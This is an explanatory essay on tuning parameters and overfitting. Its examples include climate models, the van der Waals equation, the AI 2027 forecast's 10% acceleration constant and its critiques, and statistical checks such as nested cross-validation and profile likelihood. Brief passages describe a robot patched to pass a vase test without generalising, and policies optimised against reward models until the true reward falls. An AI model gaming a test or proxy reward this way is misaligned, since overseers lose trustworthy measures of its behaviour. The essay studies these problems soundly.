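A much simplified model shows the difficulty. Let

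warming = sensitivity × (greenhouse effect − aerosol cooling)

where the terms in brackets are in watts per square metre and the sensitivity is in degrees Celsius per watt per square metre. Suppose the greenhouse effect has reached 3, the world has warmed by 1 °C, and modellers expect the greenhouse effect to rise to 5 while aerosols stay the same.

| | Sensitivity | Aerosol cooling | Warming so far | Future warming |
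|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 °C | 2 °C |
| Model B | 1.0 | 2 | 1 °C | 3 °C |

Models A and B both fit the past temperature record exactly. If A is right, B has two errors that cancel out in the past but not in the future. The record isn't enough to determine climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling separately, so a tuned fit doesn't support either forecast over the other.

The fit still supports including greenhouse gases in the model. Without them, the model could not match the record however modellers tuned it, because aerosols only cool and no positive sensitivity would turn that cooling into warming.

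Insisting on use-novelty wouldn't fix the compensating errors. If each team had taken both its parameters from laboratory work and never looked at the temperature record, each would have correctly predicted 1 °C of warming, and at least one would still be wrong about the future. *Climate models, calibration, and confirmation* (2013) similarly concludes that strong claims of confirmation may often be unwarranted, but that it would be a mistake to blame double counting.

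Epstein and Forber (2012), in *The perils of tweaking*, quote a much stricter view from the climate scientists Randall and Wielicki, who wanted modellers to measure every parameter and fix it before running the model. They called calibration "bad empiricism with a bag over its head". A milder position allows calibration but requires entirely separate data for testing.

Epstein and Forber think both positions go too far. They compare tuning to ordinary statistical estimation. If a coin comes up heads in 63 of 100 tosses, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.63, and nobody objects to using all the tosses to get it. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because statisticians know what kind of process coin tossing is, whereas a complicated simulation may have the wrong structure.

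They also warn that, apart from overfitting, a modeller can write the desired result directly into the rules. Suppose each fish in a simulated herring school turns round when it senses a predator. The simulated school reverses direction, but real schools split in two and rejoin behind the predator. The modeller therefore makes every fish in the left half turn left and every fish in the right half turn right. The school now splits correctly, and may keep doing so in test after test, but only because the modeller put the split in by hand. A robot designer makes the same kind of repair by adding a special penalty for breaking vases because the test room contains a vase. The robot will pass the test but will treat laptops no better than before.

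Steele and Werndl's later work gives more support to opponents of double counting. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they found a climate example in which standard hypothesis testing uses the same data for calibration and confirmation. But they argue that cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and predicts the rest, partly supports the intuition in favour of fresh data. In *Model-Selection Theory* (2018), they conclude that the verdict depends on the account of confirmation one adopts. This makes sense because the Bayesian comparison assesses which model the existing data favour, while cross-validation estimates how well a fitted model will predict data it hasn't seen. Someone about to use a safety heuristic in new situations mostly needs the estimate of predictive accuracy.

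Dellsén points to a disadvantage of fresh data: they are more likely to be fabricated or manipulated than data collected before the theory was proposed, when nobody had a prediction to protect. If an AI company announces that its new penalty will keep violations below 5% and then counts the violations itself, it has a motive to undercount. A successful prediction is therefore stronger evidence when someone else measures the result.

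### What adjustable parameters add and hide

Engineers often tune a model knowing that it is wrong. Hasse and Lenhard, in *Boon and Bane*, defend this practice and describe what it costs, using equations that relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a fluid. The simplest is the ideal gas law:

p = RT / v

Here p is the pressure, T the temperature and v the volume per mole (a fixed number of molecules). R could once have passed for an adjustable parameter, but the same value, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, turned out to work for every substance at low enough density. At higher densities, the molecules' own size and their attraction to each other begin to matter. In 1873, Johannes van der Waals allowed for both:

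p = RT / (v − b) − a / v²

The parameter b represents repulsion between molecules, which keeps them from overlapping, and a represents attraction. Both differ from one substance to another, so someone has to fit them to measurements. With the usual values for carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin and one litre per mole, the equation gives a pressure of 22.4 bar, compared with 24.9 bar from the ideal gas law. The equation also describes liquids and boiling, which the ideal gas law can't do. Hasse and Lenhard credit this success to the combination of a sound structure and adjustable parameters.

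Tuning hides flaws without removing them. Suppose the van der Waals equation were exactly right for carbon dioxide, and someone left out the attraction and used p = RT / (v − b). They could match the 22.4 bar exactly by setting b to −0.11 litres per mole, and checking only that measurement would not reveal the flaw. But the molecules would have a negative volume, and the predicted pressure at 0.2 litres per mole would be 18% too high.

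Hasse and Lenhard report something similar in real models of mixtures. Describing a pure substance as a mixture of two identical substances shouldn't change any result. Some of the rules engineers use for mixtures fail this logical test, as well as tests from physical theory, but still work well in practice after suitable tuning. A model can therefore perform well near the fitted data even if it contains contradictions. They warn that a tuned model is often useful only for conditions not too far from those data, and that "too far" is hard to define.

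Cheap computing has made the problem worse. Van der Waals's equation now has more than 400 variants, many used only by the group that proposed them, and modern equations may have 30 or more adjustable parameters. Hasse and Lenhard suggest comparing models only after fitting them to the same data. They also propose that a physical model should never need more adjustable parameters than a purely statistical curve that fits equally well, because otherwise the physics is probably contributing nothing. Boué's construction shows that counting parameters can't be enough by itself, but the rule is a sensible rough check on ordinary equations.

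A fitted parameter can gain credibility if an independent measurement gives a similar value. Epstein and Forber see van der Waals's equation as a success of this kind because it gave early estimates of the size and attraction of molecules, which later methods such as X-ray crystallography refined. Hasse and Lenhard are more sceptical, saying that the fitted size parameter, b, depends strongly on the choice of data and that the equation is too crude to be linked quantitatively to quantum chemistry calculations. These views are compatible if b gives the approximate size of a molecule but not a precise value. Similarly, a penalty weight might indicate that a side effect matters a great deal without measuring precisely how much.

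When tuning hides a missing cause, the remedy may be a more complicated model. Dubova and colleagues argue for this reason that simplicity is not always a good guide. They cite an analysis of Lego sets in which the relationship between price and the minimum age on the box could be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model included variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. Likewise, for the courier firm with a worn-out van, adding a term for the van's suspension complicates the rule more than raising λ does, but it helps the firm predict what will happen after a repair.

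A model that leaves out an important cause can also lead researchers to run the wrong tests. Dubova and colleagues describe a simulation of scientists who all started with flawed models. The scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with better models than those who used their current model to choose. A safety team that tests a tuned penalty only in situations where it expects trouble runs the same risk, and testing some randomly chosen situations as well would reduce that risk.

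## What happened when one assumed constant drove an AI forecast?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. Members of the group also published a forecasting model to show why they found such dates plausible. In one branch of the model, AI's abilities keep doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Nobody had measured that 10%, yet it largely determined when the branch reached its milestone.

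### Time horizons

The model measures an AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a set success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. If an AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, and less often at longer ones, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon is typically about five times as long.

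METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025. It found that the 50% horizon on software tasks had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. From 2024 onwards the doubling time was nearer 3.5 months, but that figure came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, weighed these figures and chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as their central estimate. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

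Their target was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They disagreed about the horizon an AI would need to reach this level. Lifland's central estimate was 20,000 hours, or 10 years of work, and Jurkovic's was about 250 hours.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. He gave the remaining 10% to slowing growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. In every branch, the model then added a speed-up for AI helping with AI research.

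### Endless doublings in 45 months

In the accelerating branch, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The total time for endlessly many doublings is

S = 4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so the sum S satisfies 0.9S = S − 4.5. Solving for S gives 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025, whatever its starting value.

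In general, the total is the first doubling time divided by the reduction. A reduction of 5% gives 90 months, or September 2032, and 20% gives 22.5 months, or early 2027. These are the times in months for a first doubling of 4.5 months, before any speed-up from AI research:

| Reduction per doubling | To 250 hours | To 20,000 hours | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
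| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

The other choices matter less when the reduction is larger. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to the forecast under steady growth, 8 months with a 10% reduction and 2 months with a 20% reduction.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the 10% carried no uncertainty. Each run of the simulation drew a new first doubling time, usually between 2.5 and 9 months, but every run that accelerated used the same 10%. The original write-up gave no reason for choosing 10% over other values.

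The starting horizon also had little effect on the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, that date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take 13 more years under steady growth. In the accelerating branch, they delay Lifland's 20,000-hour target by only 8 months.

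Lifland and Jurkovic had given two main reasons to expect acceleration: the trend had recently sped up, and for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. As titotal pointed out, the speed-up might be a one-off gain or the start of a new steady rate. The second reason might not apply to AI, because language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long projects.

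Other curves also fitted the data. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. One had the model's accelerating form, with a reduction of 8.4%, and the other sped up more gently. The fits were almost equally good, but by 2030 the first curve gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves, some of which relied on an argument for ignoring the earlier data points, gave arrival dates for superhuman coders ranging from 2026 to never. Roberts and Pashler warned that a close fit means little when rival theories fit as well.

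### The authors' reply

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues disagreed with most of the criticisms and said they should have given the accelerating branch more than 45%.

Lifland and his colleagues argue mainly from the possibility of an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. If it succeeds at least 80% of the time however long the task, its 80% horizon is infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. METR's original paper made the same argument. An infinite horizon seemed unreasonable to titotal, because even a thousand-year task would be enormous. Lifland and his colleagues reply that the horizon compares AI with people, so an infinite one requires only that the AI can do whatever people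 could do given enough time. They accept that its success rate might instead fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the horizon huge but finite.

They also argue that moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas very long tasks depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. A long project uses those skills repeatedly, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

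These are reasonable arguments for acceleration, but they don't imply the 10% figure. The infinite-horizon argument is even compatible with steady growth until shortly before the end, although the group thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely.

Their answer about the starting horizon is stronger. They tie the doubling time to the AI's ability, so when the Reddit test lowered the starting horizon, it should have also lengthened the first doubling. Working backwards from a doubling time of 4.5 months at 15 minutes gives one of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and the horizon would then take 163 years to become infinite.

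The group conceded several mistakes. They had spent little time comparing functions before choosing this one, and their case for acceleration was underdeveloped. A widely shared graph used a 15% reduction and didn't come from the model. The code for AI's help with research also had a bug: halfway to a superhuman coder, it multiplied the pace of software progress by 3.06 when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this alone made the median date nine months later. The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The corrections, together with a few smaller fixes of the group's own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

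Uncertainty about the 10% had little to do with that shift. When Lifland added it in May 2025, the median moved by one month, whereas a better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved it by 13 months. Allowing values on both sides of 10% mostly spreads out the forecast dates. Centering the range on 5% would have mattered much more.

The group also defended publishing an imperfect model. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about when AI will transform the job market, and refusing to give a number just hides the assumption. They think intuition plus an explicit model is better than intuition alone, and that publishing the model lets other people correct it. The nine-month bug supports that last point, because nobody could have found it in an unexplained hunch.

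titotal also accepted toy models, but objected when people presented them as rigorous research and others based life decisions on them. titotal recommends plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty. Lifland and his colleagues agree, but add that such plans must cope with AI arriving early. They have since attached a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### From 10% to 8%, and away from time horizons

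For a later version, Lifland tried to check the constant against his own experience of coding. He estimated how much easier some doublings were than others before looking at what his answers implied. His estimates implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling when he compared the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, and about 30% when he compared the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years. If those intuitions are right, no single constant is correct. The group kept a single constant anyway because they found no better function that was equally simple, and chose a central value of 8%. They thought 30% was too aggressive, and it fitted past data badly.

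The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) applies the reduction to effective compute instead of calendar time. Users can change the value or choose steady growth. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, found that switching from accelerating to steady growth delayed this milestone by five years, to 2034. But when he combined steady growth with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the milestone moved up to 2030. A forecaster can therefore get an early date by assuming either acceleration or a short doubling time.

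With Lifland's central values, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old model's accelerating branch put it in January 2027. About two of the five years came from expecting AI to help less with research before the superhuman coder arrives. The rest came from other parameter updates, slower growth in compute and staff, and including the compute needed for experiments. The change from 10% to 8% was not the main reason for the later date.

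METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that the constant could still move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone could determine the constant, because the time horizon itself is too poorly defined. Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. That forecast also depends heavily on some parameters, especially how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how readily more capable AI leads to more automation. Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses", but suggests ways to measure some of them, such as randomised trials of how much AI speeds up developers.

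### What the 2026 data showed

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that time horizons for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast growth that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, the value in the original model. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

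The horizon can grow quickly without accelerating, though. Starting from 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months, it would reach 95 minutes after one year if every doubling took the same time. If each doubling took 5%, 10% or 20% less time than the last, it would reach 104, 115 or 160 minutes. An error of about a fifth in the measured horizon would hide the difference between steady growth and the model's 10% reduction, even though the 10% reduction would make the horizon infinite less than three years later and steady growth never would. This identifiability problem is worst early on, when a forecast is most useful.

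Measurements at longer horizons would distinguish between the branches, but they are expensive because they require building tasks and paying people to complete them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027. He also leaned against interpreting the recent speed-up as acceleration, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks where the theory doesn't predict it. He thought a more likely cause was a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies couldn't sustain.

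Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that acceleration has already begun for large software projects whose results are easy to check, where an AI can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes. If that is right, the constant depends on the type of task as well as its length.

In its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, and disagreements about acceleration led to vastly different predictions. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In a simple version, Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. It must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes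 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The doubling time is still a free parameter, and surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest it is nearer 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. But an error in the doubling time now changes the forecast wait only in proportion.

The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

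### Was the forecast accurate, and was the 10% justified?

Any score for the forecast is provisional because its original median dates haven't arrived yet. In the second 2026 update, the group estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario got some things wrong, including its prediction that China's AI projects would be consolidated by mid-2026. The group grades its own work, and the percentage depends on which measures it includes and how it averages them. Even so, such a detailed scenario could easily have been much less accurate.

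Some of the credit belongs to the forecasters' judgement rather than the model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. Lifland's own overall median in April 2025 was 2030, later than either of his models gave, because he expected factors the models left out to cause delays. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the models' dates.

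The 10% was not well justified when Lifland and Jurkovic chose it. They had reasons to expect acceleration, but no evidence that favoured 10% over 5% or 20%, and they showed no uncertainty about it. The choice would still have been poorly justified if a superhuman coder arrived in August 2027, matching the original median. The original model overstated AI's help with research and neglected diminishing returns. Both errors made its dates too early, so a correct date would require some other error in the opposite direction. Better evidence for the constant would be a long run of doublings that each took about 10% less time than the last. At that rate, the tenth doubling would take about 1.7 months instead of 4.5.

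### Bio Anchors

An older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors (usually called Bio Anchors), had a similarly influential parameter. The report estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Its median date for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's was 2050.

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of horizons in AI back to that report. Cotra's horizon is the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a change has improved its performance. Feedback on a next-word prediction is almost immediate, while feedback on a business decision may take months. The required compute grows in proportion to this horizon. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a horizon 1,000 times longer delays the forecast date by five years, and one a million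 times longer delays it by ten.

Nobody knew the right horizon for transformative AI, so Cotra spread probability over values from seconds to years. This showed the uncertainty about the horizon, but errors in other parts of the model could still make the forecast wrong. Tom Davidson's later model, which estimated the compute requirement in the same way, originally gave a date of 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

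## Which tests tell an overfitted heuristic from a calibrated one?

The most direct test for overfitting is to try the heuristic on new cases. Researchers can also check whether it would fit random noise just as well and whether an extra parameter improves the fit enough to justify adding it. They can also check whether the data determine the parameter's value and whether another reasonable analysis would lead to a different conclusion.

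### Held-out data and nested cross-validation

In a held-out test, a team sets aside some of its data, tunes the heuristic on the rest, and scores it once on the part it set aside. If the heuristic scores about as well there as on the tuning data, the tuning probably didn't exploit accidents in that data. A much lower score suggests overfitting, although the held-out cases might be harder.

Scoring only once is important because picking the best of several scores on the same scenarios inflates the result. Suppose a team tries 20 values of a penalty weight, λ, on the same 100 scenarios, and every value would pass 80% of scenarios in the long run. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores averages 87.5%, of which 7.5 points are luck. Similar values of λ tend to pass the same scenarios, which reduces the inflation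 but doesn't remove it. On 100 fresh scenarios, the chosen λ would average 80%.

A team with little data may prefer cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. But if the team uses the cross-validation scores to choose λ, the winning score is too high for the same reason. Nested cross-validation fixes this by putting one cross-validation inside another:

1. Split the scenarios into five parts and set one aside.
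2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other four for every candidate λ, and keep the best value.
3. Score that value on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure, including the search for λ, works on new data. The five rounds may yield different values of λ, so the average doesn't estimate the performance of any single value.

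Both methods can mislead if near-copies of a case end up on both sides of the split. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, so it held out a whole family at a time when comparing ways to calculate an AI's time horizon. METR normally fits a separate slope for each AI, which sets how quickly that AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Giving every AI the same slope predicted the held-out families better, so the separate slopes were probably adding more noise than information. The same held-out families were used to pick the best of about a dozen methods and to score it, so the winner's score is probably slightly too high.

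Passing a held-out test is also evidence only about data of the same kind, and optimisation changes the data. In work by Wang and colleagues, reward models that reason before scoring an answer beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once training optimised a policy against them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a score for every answer. For two of the three methods, the accuracy of those scores on preference data had little or no correlation with the quality of the model's own answers.

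### Predicting results before collecting them

The strictest held-out test uses data that nobody had collected when the team chose its heuristic. Gao and colleagues ran one on their overoptimisation curves for the rise and fall of the true reward. They used a different formula for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

R is the gain in true reward, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The free parameters are a, which sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b, which sets how quickly it starts to do harm. Both depend on the reward model, and b falls steadily as the reward model gets larger.

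The KL divergence for picking the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL is 5.9. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the KL is 10.0, and the formula extrapolated well.

This test could have failed. Suppose the best-of-n formula is right, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, but someone fits the reinforcement learning formula so that the two curves agree at d = 1 and at n = 1,000. Between those points the curves stay within 5% of each other. Both are at 1.25 when n = 1,000, but by n = 60,000 the first has fallen to 1.16 and the second has risen to 1.36. The extrapolation is less impressive than a 60-fold increase in n sounds, because d only rises from 2.43 to 3.16.

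The reinforcement learning formula had an easier test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing all the data, and they rejected an alternative partly because it extrapolated badly. Since the high-KL results helped them select the formula, predicting those results from low-KL data isn't an independent check. The formula also implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, where the researchers say it probably doesn't hold. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, even though a straight line looked about right for best-of-n.

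Rafailov and colleagues tested the reinforcement learning formula on new data in 2024. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using the three direct methods with seven penalty weights each, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. With newly fitted parameters, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the general form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The result supports a curve that rises and then falls with d more than it supports the logarithm.

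*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the peak true reward depends on the amount of preference data for more recent models. It doesn't directly retest the 2022 curves. Its theory predicts that with M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. This implies that a team should relax its KL limit only as fast as the logarithm of its data grows.

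They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest models, a curve based on √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained only 80.3%. The experiment clearly rules out √M but hardly separates the two logarithmic curves at that size, though the results for larger reward models favour √(ln M). If the two logarithmic curves agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, a further thousandfold increase in data would make the total improvement since 600 comparisons 1.85 times as large under √(ln M) and 2.11 times as large under ln M.

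A successful prediction supports a heuristic only over the range tested. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to keep some fault in an AI below a target level as a power of the model's size, N. Suppose the effort is really a sum of two powers, 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5. It would look like a single power with an exponent of about 0.51 near N = 1, 1.0 near N = 100, and 1.49 near N = 10,000. A formula fitted to small models could therefore pass a held-out test on slightly larger ones and still badly underestimate the effort for very large ones.

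### Would it fit shuffled data as well?

A team can test how well a heuristic fits noise by shuffling the outcomes among the cases, repeating the entire tuning procedure and recording the fit. After many shuffles, the team counts how often the fit to shuffled data was at least as good as the fit to the real data.

Suppose five of the courier firm's drivers carry 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 parcels and break 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 of them. A straight line explains 81% of the variation in breakages. There are 120 ways to assign the five breakage counts to the drivers, and a rising line fits only 5 of them at least this well, including the real one, so chance alone would produce such a good fit about 4% of the time. If the firm would also have accepted a falling line, the figure is 10 in 120, or about 8%. A curve with five parameters fits all 120 arrangements perfectly, so its perfect fit to the real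 one is no evidence for it.

The team has to repeat every step it took with the real data on each shuffled set. If it tried 72 versions of a heuristic and kept the best, it should do the same with the shuffled data. Otherwise the comparison leaves out the luck in the search.

If the heuristic fits the real data no better than it fits shuffled data, either it is too flexible or there are too few data to show a real relationship. A much better fit to the real data is only modest support, because it shows that some relationship exists without showing that the heuristic describes it correctly. For example, shuffling the release dates of AI models would remove the upward trend in time horizons. Steady and accelerating growth would both fit the real dates much better than the shuffled ones, so the test couldn't show which is right.

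Shuffling can also make a coincidence look meaningful. Two quantities that both rise over several years, such as a firm's deliveries and the length of tasks AI can do, match each other far better in their true order than after shuffling. Comparing their month-to-month changes or shuffling whole blocks of months is a fairer test.

### Does an extra parameter pay for itself?

An information criterion adds a charge for each parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. For models with normally distributed errors, it is

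AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. With 20 observations:

| Model | k | Squared error | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| one parameter | 1 | 10 | −11.9 |
| second parameter, small gain | 2 | 9.5 | −10.9 |
| second parameter, large gain | 2 | 6 | −20.1 |

The second parameter is justified only if it cuts the squared error from 10 to below about 9.05, so a cut to 6 is enough but a cut to 9.5 is not. BIC, another common criterion, uses a penalty of ln n per parameter instead of 2, which lowers the threshold here to about 8.6.

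The model with the lowest AIC will probably predict new data of the same kind better than the others compared, but all of them may still be wrong. AIC also counts only the parameters in the final formula, so it ignores rejected versions. Boué's one-parameter formula gets an excellent AIC even though it can match any list of data, because k is 1 and the error is almost zero. When someone chose a penalty weight to make a robot behave well, there is often no squared error to put into the AIC formula, in which case held-out scenarios are the better test.

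When rival formulas have the same number of parameters, AIC's penalty for parameters cancels and only the fit matters. With ten models, Aouad and colleagues' figures of 99.2% and 99.0% give an AIC difference of about 2, a weak preference for √(ln M).

The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar comparison, using a score for how well a model predicts each observation when fitted to the others. It tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability: a straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. Their scores differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities of success were equally accurate. Yet the curve that levels off almost never reached a time horizon of one month, while the other three always reached it eventually. This is a reason to report all four forecasts instead of only the one with the slightly better score.

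### Do the data determine the parameter?

A heuristic can predict well even if many other values of its parameter would fit the data about as well. Profile likelihood can check for this. The analyst fixes the parameter at one value, refits all the others as well as possible, records the fit, and repeats this across a range of values. If the resulting profile has a sharp peak, the data determine the parameter. A flat profile means they don't, and one that is flat on only one side gives just an upper or lower limit. Under the usual approximation, with 20 observations and normal errors, a 95% range includes every value whose squared error is at most 21% above the minimum.

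Refitting the other parameters is essential because they can compensate. The *AI 2027* model's 10% reduction in each successive doubling time is an example. Suppose an AI's time horizon is 15 minutes at the start and 95 minutes a year later. For each reduction, the first doubling time can be adjusted to fit both measurements exactly:

| Reduction per doubling | Refitted first doubling (months) | Horizon at six months (minutes) | Months until infinite |
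|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 38 | never |
| 5% | 4.7 | 37 | 94 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 35 | 49 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 33 | 27 |

A measurement at six months would have to be accurate to within about 6% to distinguish steady growth from a 10% reduction. METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, so the profile would be almost flat.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same problem in scaling laws, the formulas that companies use to predict how a larger model will perform. They searched for every combination of parameter values that fits nearly as well as the best one, rather than computing profiles for single parameters. Their algorithm divides the possible values into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any combination in a box could have, and discards the box if that error is too high. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the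 process.

On artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they predicted a large model would need to reach a given performance. On four sets of real results, including those for Llama 3, fits at least as good as the standard one differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that range comes from poor searching, because the standard method's error was 2% to 180% above the true minimum. Poor searching can also spoil a profile, because if the refitting gets stuck, a value may look worse than it is and the peak will look too sharp.

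When the data don't determine a parameter, analysts should collect data for which its possible values predict different results. Until then, they should report the range of values that fit. Even if one value fits much better than the others, the model may still be wrong.

### How far can the setting move before the conclusion changes?

Even when a parameter is a value judgement, sensitivity analysis can find the values at which a conclusion changes.

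Suppose a rating scores two AI companies on two criteria. Company A gets 8 and 4, and company B gets 5 and 6. If the first criterion has weight w and the second 1 − w, then A's total is 4 + 4w and B's is 6 − w. The totals are equal at w = 0.4. A weight of 0.3 puts B ahead by 5.7 to 5.2, and a weight of 0.5 puts A ahead by 6 to 5.5. If every reasonable reader would pick a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, the ranking is robust even if they disagree on the exact weight. If reasonable weights run from 0.3 to 0.5, the rater should say that the order depends on the weight.

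Changing one setting at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Two changes that each leave the result intact may reverse it together, so an analyst should also vary settings jointly. A setting that hardly matters now may also matter later. METR's calculation used to include a small penalty on steep success curves, with a constant that set its strength. When METR corrected this in March 2026, the 50% horizons of older models changed little, but those of recent models fell by up to 20%. The recent models could do most of the tasks in the test suite, so few hard tasks were left to constrain the curve, and the penalty had more influence.

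Changing the data can be as informative as changing a setting. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the change could only improve its record. A confidence interval would not reveal this problem. Under the standard curve, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope gentler, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks.

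### Rerunning every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis varies all the choices in a study. Researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, preferably before seeing any results, and run every combination. If nearly all combinations support a conclusion, it doesn't depend on a lucky choice. If the results disagree, the researchers then look for the choice responsible.

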